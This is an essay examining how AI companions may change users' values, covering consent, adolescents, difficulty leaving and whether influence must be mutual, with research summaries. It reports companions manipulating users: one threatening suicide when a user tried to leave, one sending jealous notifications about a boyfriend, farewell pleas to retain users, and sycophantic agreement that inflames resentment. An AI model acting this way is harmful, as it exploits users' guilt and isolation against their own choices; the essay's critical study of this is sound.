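Sometimes a person wants to give up the chance to refuse. Derek Parfit described such a case in the 1970s and returned to it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self and not as her husband, and in middle age he does ask her to revoke the document.

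Parfit thought that the man's wife might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man. She may think the older man can't release her from it. But the older man will have to live with the result, and he may have learned something about running estates that the young man was too inexperienced to consider. The young man treated every possible change of mind as corruption, which ruled out the chance that he would change for good reasons.

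Ana could try something similar. Because she knows how tempting the next promotion will be, she might tell her companion to keep going even if she later asks it to stop. If she does ask, the companion must disregard either her earlier consent or her present refusal.

Ana's case differs from the nobleman's in a way that favours the refusal. His document gives away land, while her instruction would let the companion keep working on her mind against her will. Consent to ongoing influence of that kind has to be ongoing too, much as a patient who agreed to a course of treatment can refuse the next session. The nobleman also trusted his wife to use her judgment, and the peasants stood to lose if she gave way, whereas a company that refused to stop would be keeping a customer.

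The companion can still give some weight to Ana's earlier wish. It could remind her once of what she had said, or wait a day before deleting the plan, if she had asked for that.

A companion should be more cautious about a request to continue changing a user's values than about a request to stop. If it has already changed Ana's values, her enthusiasm for further change may be a result of that change, as Beth's approval of her new character was. The companion should therefore honour a refusal without demanding an explanation, but check a request for more against what Ana originally wanted. The drawback is that a passing temptation will sometimes end a change that the user would have been glad to complete.

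### What psychedelic therapy adds

Psychedelic therapy raises this problem in practice. A patient who takes psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, for depression may have an experience unlike any other, and some people report a lasting change in outlook. In 2020 William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued for "enhanced consent", in which clinicians tell patients about the possibility of personal transformation as well as the usual medical risks. Patients can then consider whether they want their values to stay as they are.

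Whether enhanced consent is enough depends on what consent is for. One purpose is to prevent trespass, meaning anything done to a patient without their authorisation. Enhanced consent can achieve this, because a patient who takes the drug after being told it may change their outlook has authorised that risk. The other purpose is to help patients choose what fits their values. Disclosure helps much less with this, because it can't include which values they will have afterwards or how they will then see the treatment.

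A warning that a companion may change what a user cares about would be worth giving if it were specific. A user would learn almost nothing from "This app may influence you," but could use the information that people who discuss personal problems with a chatbot every day tend to become more willing to confide in AI.

Psilocybin sessions happen on fixed dates and nobody can halt the drug halfway, so clinicians have to put most of their effort into preparation. With an AI companion, there are thousands of chances to pause but no single moment of transformation to prepare for, so a company that relied on a disclosure at sign-up would be copying the part of the clinical model that least suits its product.

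Clinicians also screen patients and owe them professional duties, but even these protections may not make a patient's consent adequate. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, argue that informed consent is inadequate for transformative decisions that patients and clinicians make together, with an imbalance of power and expertise between them. A companion's user also faces an imbalance, because the company may hold records of millions of conversations while the user knows only their own.

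### Adolescents

All these forms of consent assume that a person already has fairly settled values to compare a change against. Teenagers are still forming theirs, and many of them use chatbots. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published research alongside its discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) in which 81% of children had used a chatbot in the past six months, compared with 64% of adults. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the children's ages as 11 to 17, but Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) gives them as 8 to 17. More than a third of the children who used chatbots did so daily, and 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or someone to talk to.

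The last figure suggests that companionship is a minority use among children, but it covers a wide age range and doesn't measure how deep the relationships are. DIGIT reports a separate Ofcom survey in which 11% of all 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Many children in that research didn't seem to distinguish between different AI tools, and few questioned whether what AI told them was accurate. A child who doesn't question a chatbot's facts is unlikely to notice that it is also affecting their values.

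English law lets a child under 16 consent to medical treatment if they understand well enough what it involves, a test the House of Lords set out in the Gillick case of 1985. It is a sensible model because it ties consent to the particular decision. A 14-year-old may understand a filling well, but a companion's gradual influence is much harder to grasp, even for adults, so the child's ability to consent to a filling wouldn't establish that they could consent to that influence.

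On Silver's view, the right to stay as one is protects what a person has made of themselves through past choices. The newly autonomous have made few, and he acknowledges in a footnote that they may therefore have little or no such claim against being compelled to change. Yet he also thinks that parents would wrong Samuel, a strong 17-year-old student, by forcing him to skip his last year of school and start university early. The two judgments are compatible if Samuel has been making his own decisions for some time, but they leave a 13-year-old with little protection at the age when influence may matter most.

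Joel Feinberg's idea of the child's right to an open future is a better basis for protecting younger adolescents. It holds that adults should avoid closing off options that the child will later be entitled to choose among. The right applies even if the child has no settled values to defend, and a companion violates it by hardening a passing identity or grievance into a fixed one. Parents have more latitude than a company because they have duties to the child and must answer for the child's upbringing. They may take a 13-year-old to church every week, but it doesn't follow that a companion may try to convert the child or talk them out of their religion.

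Consent at the start is particularly weak protection for teenagers. Children of the Digital Age describes a study in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran 180 test conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. About one in 30 replies from the mainstream systems were rated high-risk. Companions presented greater risks than general assistants, and harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on. The tests involved no children and were no longer than ten prompts, so they can't show what happens over a year. But they suggest that a teenager, or a parent checking an app for a few minutes, could easily think it safer than it is.

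The UK government's plans address a narrower danger. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, reports a proposal to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, and objects that teenagers overwhelmingly use ChatGPT, and use it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. Ben's kind of drift can happen without romance. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* says that the existing Online Safety Act doesn't cover some chatbots, such as those that talk only to one user, don't search the web and can't produce pornography.

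Staged consent could still work for older teenagers if the terms were tighter. A 16-year-old might ask a companion for help becoming less shy, with frequent reviews and an adult involved. An open-ended invitation to rethink what matters in life would be harder to justify, since neither the teenager nor the company could say what it authorised. The adult needn't always be a parent. A gay teenager may have good reason to hide these conversations from a hostile family, and a rule that sent every review to the parents would put that teenager at risk. A school counsellor or youth worker whom the teenager trusts could take the parent's place.

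## Freedom to leave and to turn back

Staged consent protects Ana only if she can actually stop at a checkpoint. The same is true of course correction, which Ammann made a condition of legitimate change. If Ana could cancel at any time but would never bring herself to, her agreement at each review would mean little more than that she hadn't refused.

Cancelling a subscription usually takes a few minutes, so the serious obstacles to leaving are psychological and social. Ben might be so attached to his companion that leaving would hurt. His friends might have stopped inviting him out, so that he has no other company. Or he might still want to open the app every night, even though he now gets little from it.

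Each of these obstacles supports a different conclusion about his consent. Attachment can be a good reason to stay, since people become attached to what they value. Losing his alternatives makes the companion his best option without improving it. If he still wants to use the companion but no longer enjoys it, that desire gives him no reason to stay, so his continued use is poor evidence that he still agrees to what the companion is doing to him.

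Leaving is also different from turning back. Ben could delete the app tomorrow and still find people tiring to confide in. To turn back, he would need to recover his old preference and have friends to confide in.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the motivation to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler, for example, may still strongly want to play a slot machine that stopped being fun years ago.

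In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with chatbots that act like friends. They needed to vary one model's friendliness by precise amounts. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before producing the next word. The researchers assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a "relationship-seeking" reply with a "relationship-avoiding" one. The relationship-seeking replies used humour, claimed feelings and life experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user.

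From these pairs they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers. Adding it to the activations at one middle layer of the model Llama-3.1-70B made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. They scaled the vector by a multiplier, λ. Each participant talked to one of five versions of the model, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), 0.5 or 1.

Written instructions to be warm or formal would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

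In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a value of λ and a subject, either personal matters or UK policy, and gave a random half a model that remembered earlier conversations through summaries. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

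The table compares the versions with λ above zero to those with λ below zero in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average advantage of relationship-seeking models | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | None detected | Difference stayed stable |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose with all models, faster with relationship-seeking ones |
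| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points | Fell with all models, faster with relationship-seeking ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Compared at the end, adjusting for answers at the start |

The relationship-seeking models lost some of their appeal, but less than it might appear from the first row. About half of the narrowing of the gap between the two came from people growing to like the colder models more. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, or roughly three points over the month.

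Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access altogether. In earlier weeks they knew they would be back on Monday, so the rise may partly reflect the approaching end of access. The difference between warm and cold models is more reliable, because both groups faced the same ending.

The researchers also tested behaviour. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session trial. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials, and participants were no more likely on average to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones.

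Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals and found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. The difference was larger, one more in every 11, when people who discussed personal topics with a relationship-seeking model were compared with people who discussed policy debates with a relationship-avoiding one.

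The main weakness of this analysis is that it measured wanting by sadness at parting. Someone can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to extend it, so the measure may capture attachment instead. Intentions to seek AI companionship are closer to wanting, and relationship-seeking models did increase those. But the participants never tried to stop, and the researchers paid them to take part. The trial therefore shows that relationship-seeking models can make people want more of them while their novelty fades, but not that anyone found it hard to quit.

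Participants gained little in exchange. Relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but after a month they had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, which covered anxiety, depression, loneliness and contact with others. People who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same, so the gap may reflect a benefit from discussing policy rather than harm from discussing personal matters.

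Attachment usually deepens in good human relationships too, even as the excitement fades. As Kirk and colleagues point out, the worrying finding is that people felt sadder about parting while also feeling less understood.

Giving the model memory mostly had no detectable effect, although participants clearly noticed it. It did make the model seem slightly more like a friend and AI seem slightly more conscious. People also had the impression that relationship-seeking models remembered them, even when those models had no memory. Limiting what companions can remember might therefore do less to keep users free than limiting how companions behave. However, the results cover only a month, and after three years a companion may hold a record of someone's life that they would be reluctant to lose.

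### Fewer people to go back to

Ben's alternatives to the companion could shrink in two ways. He could come to prefer the companion, as people did in the month-long ChatGPT trial when they talked about personal matters, or he could neglect his friendships until they fade. The second is harder to undo because repairing a friendship depends on the friend as well as on Ben.

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. Those who were more engaged with chatbots by then spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. The links were weak. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive than average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time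 with people.

This fits the idea that companions displace friends, but also other explanations. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. Someone whose friends had moved away might have turned to a chatbot, for example. Whatever the cause, the study establishes that heavy users tend to have less human company to return to.

Another problem is that 63% of the original participants did not return. Many had left the recruitment platform, but people who had used chatbots most intensively and those with higher well-being were also less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which uses each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning and adjusts the results accordingly. It can't fully correct for differences that the survey didn't measure.

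The study also offers some reassurance that many people can leave, as 108 of the 439 who returned had stopped using chatbots. The best predictor of staying was how much chatbots were part of someone's daily life at the start. Using them mainly for companionship, or telling them a lot about oneself, made no significant difference, so habit may keep more people using chatbots than affection does.

### Breaking up with a companion

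Surveys provide little evidence about what happens when someone tries to leave. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Six of them had ended the relationship.

One woman decided to delete her companion after her exams because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. When she logged in again several years later to find material for the study, the companion said it had missed her. Another participant wanted to leave the app Kindroid but went back, partly because the characters' moving faces made them seem alive.

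A third user had a companion modelled on a mentally ill character from a novel. It became possessive, and when she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She left, but the experience frightened her enough that she is wary of trying another AI relationship. Leaving was hard more because she felt responsible for something that seemed to need her than because she was attached to it.

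Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, so their interviews can't establish how common such experiences are. They do show that the obstacles can continue after someone has decided to leave. The farewell tactics in companion apps may keep someone for only another minute, but that minute could matter more to someone about to delete the app than to someone going to bed.

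Leaving can also hurt when nothing obstructs it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married man who role-played as a prince with a female knight who protected him. He noticed he was constantly thinking about this world and uninstalled the app for his family's sake. Although he knew the knight was only code, he felt empty and broken afterwards. He was free to leave in the sense that matters most, because he judged that he should stop and then did.

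Poonsiriwong and colleagues concluded from about 800 Reddit posts that people who ended the relationship themselves found more closure than those whose companion changed or disappeared. Those who thought they could reverse the loss often got stuck trying. One user kept feeding old conversations into a new chatbot despite knowing that the revived companion would soon malfunction, and described being unable to stop. This is much closer to wanting without liking than anything in the steering-vector trial. The benefit of choosing to leave is less certain, because people who do so may already have been losing interest.

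*Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, a PsyPost report on a study, describes similar difficulties. Deleting the app had mixed results, and many users found that willpower was not enough. People who used chatbots for escapist role-play did better when they replaced it with drawing or writing fan fiction.

### When the company changes the companion

Users may struggle to end a relationship that a company can end overnight. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research by De Freitas and colleagues, who compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many ChatGPT users found colder than the model they were used to.

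Across 54,861 posts, the share with negative sentiment rose from 13% to 38% among Replika users and from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users. Some wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed".

People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, and an angry post can't establish a diagnosis. The research still gives some idea of how hard leaving would be for strongly attached users. It may overstate the difficulty, since a loss that someone chooses can be easier to bear than one that a company imposes.

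These updates also affect people who don't want to leave. If the company replaced Ana's companion halfway through her project, she might lose the help she was relying on to redirect it. Users need to be able to stop a change, and they need some warning before the company stops or redirects it.

Some of the bond may transfer to a replacement. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, the users' perceptions of the chatbot had moved significantly closer to how they saw their own companions. If that generalises, users may find it easier to leave a particular product than to give up AI companionship, and competition between companies would do little for someone who wants to give it up.

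### Whether these bonds amount to attachment or addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call people's ties to AI. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that Onour Impram and Attila Szabo led a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none of them establishes either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

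Their standard for attachment comes from classic attachment theory, in which a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. They consider use problematic when a person loses control of the habit, lets it crowd out other priorities, or continues despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

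According to Harvard's D3 Institute, De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they offer instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. In one study the institute describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a viewpoint article based on emerging clinical observations, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use within a framework of behavioural addiction.

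The sceptics are right that the measurements are imprecise. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance, so a programmer who couldn't work without a chatbot might score as emotionally dependent. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or vanished. They found reports of distress resembling that of a breakup, but no proof of a clinical disorder. Impram and Szabo's review was not exhaustive, and they had to reconstruct their selection of studies because the original search records had not survived.

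Judging whether a value change is legitimate doesn't require a diagnosis. Ben could fall well short of addiction and still have too few friends left for leaving to be a reasonable option. Someone else could meet all four criteria for attachment and still be able to leave, as many people leave marriages. The dispute over addiction matters most when the desire to keep using a companion outlasts the enjoyment. If users rarely lose control, most who stay are choosing to, and others should be slow to override that choice.

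### Human friendships are hard to leave too

Defenders of AI companions can reply that people find human relationships at least as hard to leave. A woman married for thirty years would grieve if she left her husband. Most of her friends are also his, and she may have stayed through long periods with little joy. Few people would conclude from this that the couple's influence on each other's values was illegitimate.

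*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. We would expect roughly the same of any relationship that people value. Difficulty in leaving can't by itself count against a companion, because people would probably miss any good one.

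The difficulty of leaving does count against a companion when it comes from something other than the relationship's value to the user. Suppose two users would find it equally painful to stop. One would miss conversations that help him think. The other would feel guilty because her companion has told her it will be lonely without her. When a human friend says this, it is usually true and gives her a reason to consider staying. She has no good grounds for believing it of a chatbot, so her guilt makes leaving harder without giving her a good reason to stay.

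Helping to remove the user's alternatives also counts against a companion. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed said her companion was jealous of her boyfriend. While she was visiting him, it sent notifications asking why she was with him and claiming it could be better. People condemn this conduct in human partners too, so the standard isn't unique to machines. A companion that is merely available every evening is less culpable than one that disparages a boyfriend, though over several years it might leave the user just as isolated.

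The remaining difference is that a third party owns the companion, as Justice Everywhere's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* points out. The company that owns it can test different versions on many users and keep the one that fewest people leave, which a husband trying to save his marriage can't do. If a company selects a companion's behaviour this way, the companion is hard to leave partly by design, even when no single reply seems manipulative.

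One way to apply this standard is to ask how hard leaving would be if the company removed everything that served only to keep users there, such as pleas to stay, notifications expressing jealousy and promises of one more thing. Any remaining difficulty would be the ordinary difficulty of losing something they value. Warmth is hard to classify because users enjoy it for its own sake, but it also makes them sadder to leave. The steering-vector trial found no lasting health benefit from a warmer model, but enjoyment is also a benefit, and adults may reasonably choose a warmer model for that reason.

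Ana would probably pass this test most easily. Her new attitude to promotions doesn't depend on the companion's continued presence, so she could stop using it, like the interviewee who deleted a chat after learning to analyse social situations alone. Ben could stop too, but his evenings would be empty, partly because his companion is always available. He would have a better chance of turning back if he rebuilt a friendship or two before deleting the app.

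Chitra might find it easy to leave her companion and very hard to return to her faith. Her congregation may not welcome her back, and she can't decide to believe again the way she might decide to resubscribe to the companion. Those obstacles come mostly from her community and from the nature of belief, so they don't count against the companion. They would if it had urged her to break with her family and congregation while she was still making up her mind.

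## Whether influence must run both ways

Suppose Chitra had discussed her doubts with a friend from her congregation instead of an AI companion. Over those months the friend might have drawn her away from her faith, but she might equally have weakened or strengthened the friend's. Many people feel that a friend's influence is acceptable partly because each friend can change the other. A companion has no faith to lose, so it seems to risk nothing when it influences her.

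### How friends shape each other

The best-known philosophical account of this mutual shaping is Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett's *Friendship and the Self* (1998). They argued that close friends are distinctively receptive to each other's direction and interpretation. They rejected the idea that friends are essentially people who resemble each other, since very different people can be close, and the idea that friendship consists in sharing secrets, since people also tell secrets to their therapists.

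Direction means that a friend's interests can influence someone who doesn't share them. A man who has never cared for ballet may go because his friend loves it, and come to care about it himself. Interpretation means that people come to see themselves partly as their friends see them. In Cocking and Kennett's example, Judy teases John about always wanting to be right. He had never noticed this, but recognises it once she points it out. It becomes a running joke between them, and he starts to take himself less seriously.

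Companions can direct and interpret their users in a similar way. Ben's companion could get him interested in jazz, and Omar's could persuade him that he is someone who never gives up. But Judy is also open to John's direction and interpretation, and it is much less clear that a companion is open to its user's.

### The Michelangelo phenomenon

Psychologists have measured a related process in couples. Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues (1999), in *Close Partner as Sculptor of the Ideal Self*, named it the Michelangelo phenomenon, after the sculptor's idea that he was releasing a figure already present in the stone. In a couple, the figure is a person's ideal self, meaning the skills, traits and achievements they would like to have. A partner "affirms" this ideal by seeing and treating the person in ways that fit it. If Mary wants to be more sociable, for example, John might steer a dinner conversation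 towards one of her best stories. An indifferent or disapproving partner can move a person further from their ideal.

Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues (2009) tested this in several ways in *The Part of Me That You Bring Out*. The last column of the table gives the standardised coefficient, β. A β of 0.4 means that people whose partners were one standard deviation more affirming reported, on average, 0.4 standard deviations more movement towards their ideal selves.

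| Participants | Source of the ratings | β |
|---|---|---|
| 187 couples | Their own questionnaires | 0.26 |
| The same couples, filmed discussing a goal for six minutes | Their own ratings of the film | 0.57 |
| The same films | Trained observers | 0.60 |
| 274 people in couples | Their own questionnaires | 0.37 |
| 191 friends of these people | The friends' questionnaires | 0.48 |
| The same 274 people | Diaries kept for eight days | 0.47 |
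| 103 couples, six months apart | Change in their own ratings | 0.14 |
| 69 students, every two weeks for six months | Change in their own ratings | 0.11 |

The larger figures come from people who rated both their partner's support and their own progress at about the same time. Someone who is happy in their marriage may rate both generously. The figure from observers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the observers rated progress by whether the person seemed motivated at the end of the conversation. However, one partner's account of the support also predicted the other's account of the progress, so generous ratings can't explain all of the association.

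The figures in the last two rows are much smaller, but they are better evidence of influence because they track change. Rusbult and colleagues point out that people's ratings barely changed over six months, which left little change for affirmation to predict. On this evidence, a partner's influence is real but modest.

Most of the early research involved young adults, but Bühler, Weidmann and colleagues found much the same pattern among 505 people in Switzerland aged 18 to 90 in *Does Michelangelo Care About Age?* (2018). Bühler, Finkenauer and Grob later studied 163 couples in *A dyadic personality perspective on the Michelangelo phenomenon* (2020). They found that emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable people tended to do better on measures of affirmation and growth, while their partners' personalities made little difference. Some of the apparent effect of an affirming partner may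 therefore come from the personality of the person being affirmed.

Two further findings suggest that flattery is a poor way to help someone grow. *The Michelangelo Phenomenon*, a review by Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro (2009), describes a study in which people rated 25 attributes, such as warmth and talkativeness. A partner's encouragement was associated with more growth when the attributes were part of the person's own ideal. Encouraging attributes that are merely considered desirable had no such link once the researchers took that ideal into account. If Mary wants to get fit, praise for her taste in clothes is pleasant but doesn't help much. The four-study paper also compared six explanations of how partners help, and three independently predicted growth: believing in the person's potential, being skilled at drawing it out, and challenging them.

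Partners can also promote their own ideals for a person rather than the person's own. Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro call this the Pygmalion phenomenon and report that it is associated with lower well-being for the person and the couple. Similarly, a companion that steered Ana towards hobbies to keep her subscribed would be promoting the company's ideal of a customer.

This research fits Ana best, since her wish to care less about status describes a self she would like to become. It is less informative about how such ideals change. Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues (2005), in *Self-processes in interdependent relationships*, write that partners shape each other's values, but the studies mostly measured progress towards goals that people had already named, such as finishing a master's degree or becoming closer to God. If Omar had listed surgery as a goal two years ago, his companion's praise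 would count as affirmation under this measure until someone asked him to list his goals again.

The studies also don't test whether influence has to be mutual. The 69 students took part without their partners, and the measure doesn't require John to change when Mary does.

### The argument from mutuality

The intuition about Chitra and her friend can be set out as an argument:

1. Friends may change each other's values because each is open to being changed by the other.
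2. A companion is not open to being changed by its user in that way.
3. So a companion lacks the licence that friends have.

Being open to influence in return might justify influencing someone because it restrains the influencer. Chitra's friend could lose her trust by pushing too hard, and would mind losing it. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Code That Binds Us* that an AI assistant is invulnerable to the sanctions people ordinarily use on each other, such as disappointment, righteous anger or a loss of respect. Chitra can cancel her subscription or give a reply a thumbs down, but these sanctions affect the company, and training on her ratings may only make the companion more sycophantic.

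Openness could also be evidence of good faith. Someone who would change their own mind if Chitra gave them a good reason is probably trying to find out what is true, whereas someone who would keep pressing whatever she said is trying to get a particular result. A machine might satisfy this justification but not the first, or the reverse, because this one concerns how a person responds to reasons and the first concerns what they stand to lose.

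### Influence without mutuality

Much of the influence that people value runs in one direction. A novel can change what a reader cares about long after its author has died. Teachers change their pupils far more than the pupils change them, and therapy is deliberately one-sided. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that many good human relationships, such as those between parents and young children, aren't fully reciprocal. Legitimate influence therefore doesn't always require mutual openness.

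Defenders of the argument can reply that these cases have other protections. Every reader of a novel gets the same text, which critics can discuss in public and which doesn't change in response to what moves a particular reader. A teacher works within a syllabus, alongside colleagues, and usually in front of a class. Therapists have training and professional rules. A companion's influence is as private and as closely fitted to the person as a friend's. A companion that lacks a friend's openness to influence therefore needs some other protection, but lacking that openness is not enough to show that it has none.

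Mutual openness doesn't make influence legitimate by itself either. Cocking and Kennett's *Friendship and Moral Danger* (2000) argues that a good friend can lead someone into serious wrongdoing because friends are so receptive to each other. This doesn't settle whether the influence is legitimate, since people can reach bad values by a fair process. A clearer counterexample is a couple who each get their way by sulking until the other feels guilty. After ten years, he has given up his ambitions and she has given up her friends. Both have changed a great deal, and their influence is mutual, but each has manipulated the other.

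A weaker version of the argument remains, in which openness to influence is one protection among several, and friends rely on it heavily because they have few others. If so, a companion's lack of openness is a reason to look for other protections, and it matters exactly what the companion lacks.

### What it could mean for a companion to change

Users often feel that their companion has changed through knowing them, and in some sense they are right. The forum post *Human-AI relationality is already here* argues that conversations with language models are inherently reciprocal, because what people put in affects what comes out. If Chitra writes bitterly about her congregation, she will get a different reply than if she had written fondly. But the model adapts only within the chat, and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any text, are the same afterwards.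 Responding differently to different input, as a piano does, doesn't show that the model has changed its mind.

Memory makes the change last longer. The software may save a note that Chitra has left her church and add it to the model's input in later conversations. The companion will then stop asking how the service went, as a considerate friend would. But the note records a fact about her, and it needn't change what the companion would tell anyone about religion or how it would treat the next person with doubts.

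Retraining does alter the weights, and so changes the companion's general dispositions. If the company trains on its users' conversations, Chitra will have contributed to that change. But she will be one of perhaps millions of users, the effect may come months later, and the company decides what the training rewards. Her influence resembles that of a viewer on a long-running television series, whose writers may respond to the audience as a whole without considering what that particular viewer thought.

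A companion changes most like a friend when it revises a commitment for a reason. Suppose Omar's companion has told him that giving up surgery would be a mistake, and he replies that he only chose surgery to please his father. An open friend would treat that as a reason to reconsider. If he replies that the remark annoyed him, a friend might apologise or drop the subject, but would have no reason to think differently about surgery.

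Current language models can follow an argument and change their conclusion, and with memory the new conclusion can persist. But a sycophantic companion that gave in to please Omar would produce the same words as one persuaded by his argument. To tell the difference, an observer would need to know whether the companion would have kept its view if Omar had merely been annoyed, and whether it would have accepted a good reason that he didn't want to hear.

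A companion that passed this test would satisfy the good-faith justification for a friend's licence to influence the user, whether or not it was conscious, but it would still have nothing to lose. Greater openness to influence isn't always desirable. Developers have good reasons to prevent users from arguing a companion out of its refusal to encourage self-harm, and most people would want a friend to be just as firm about that.

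### When user and companion amplify each other

Mutual influence can go wrong when one party mostly reflects the other's views. Manzini and colleagues warn that assistants may lead users into self-reinforcing spirals of values, beliefs and preferences, comparable to the echo chambers of social media. They don't measure this risk, but a simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how such a spiral would differ from friendship.

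Suppose Chitra's resentment of her congregation is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Her companion always expresses one point more resentment than she feels, because vivid agreement pleases her. Each week her resentment rises by 0.2 points, a fifth of the gap between them. After 20 weeks, hers has reached 8 and the companion has moved from 5 to 9 in response to her, so both have changed.

Now suppose she talks to a friend whose resentment is 2, and each week both of them move a fifth of the way towards the other. After one week she is at 3.6 and the friend is at 2.4, and they eventually settle at about 3. The companion's higher number came entirely from Chitra's, whereas the friend has brought in an independent view, perhaps because the friend remembers how the congregation helped her family through an illness.

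The friend's influence is better because friends usually have separate lives from which a correction might come, whereas a companion that takes its cue from the user would have followed Chitra just as readily in the opposite direction. Even so, two friends can make each other angrier over a shared grievance. The friend's moderation isn't what makes the influence better, since a friend who started at 9 because of something the minister had done might have made Chitra much angrier, and for a good reason.

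A companion that only matched her would leave her at 4 in this calculation, though it might make her more certain. Developers could therefore reduce the spiral by training companions not to exaggerate, but the companions would still need some basis for disagreeing.

### Companions and self-image

Judy could tell John something about himself because she had watched him argue with other people. In *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger examines what happens when an AI companion takes over this role. According to Leuenberger, people use their picture of themselves to plan their lives and relate to others, and other people's reactions help form that picture. Someone whose jokes get laughs, for example, may conclude that they are funny.

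A companion's reactions are often poor evidence for such conclusions. Leuenberger explains on Justice Everywhere that a companion knows only what the user chooses to share, and can't watch them with other people or ask anyone else about them. If Ben describes a quarrel in which he was patient and his friend was unreasonable, the companion can't find out that he shouted unless he tells it. Companions also tend not to respond to cruelty with the anger or self-defence a person would show, so a user who abuses one may come to think the behaviour is tolerable.

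Leuenberger also finds advantages. Conversation that centres on the user can prompt reflection, as keeping a diary does, and may even expose self-deception. It is easier to admit something embarrassing to a listener who won't judge. People can also try out a way of being that they would be afraid to show others. A shy user might practise being assertive, or someone might speak for the first time about a hidden part of their identity.

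These benefits depend partly on the relationship being one-sided. A friend has their own needs and feelings, and may be shocked or bored. The one-sidedness therefore helps a person explore possible identities, but it also makes the companion a bad judge of who that person is. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable their companion is. That would help those who want criticism, though the people who most need it may be the least likely to change the setting.

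### Whether an AI can be a friend

If AI companions could be genuine friends, they might be entitled to influence a user's values as friends do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on friendship reports that nearly every philosophical account requires friends to care about each other for the other's sake. Most philosophers therefore conclude that today's AI doesn't qualify as a friend.

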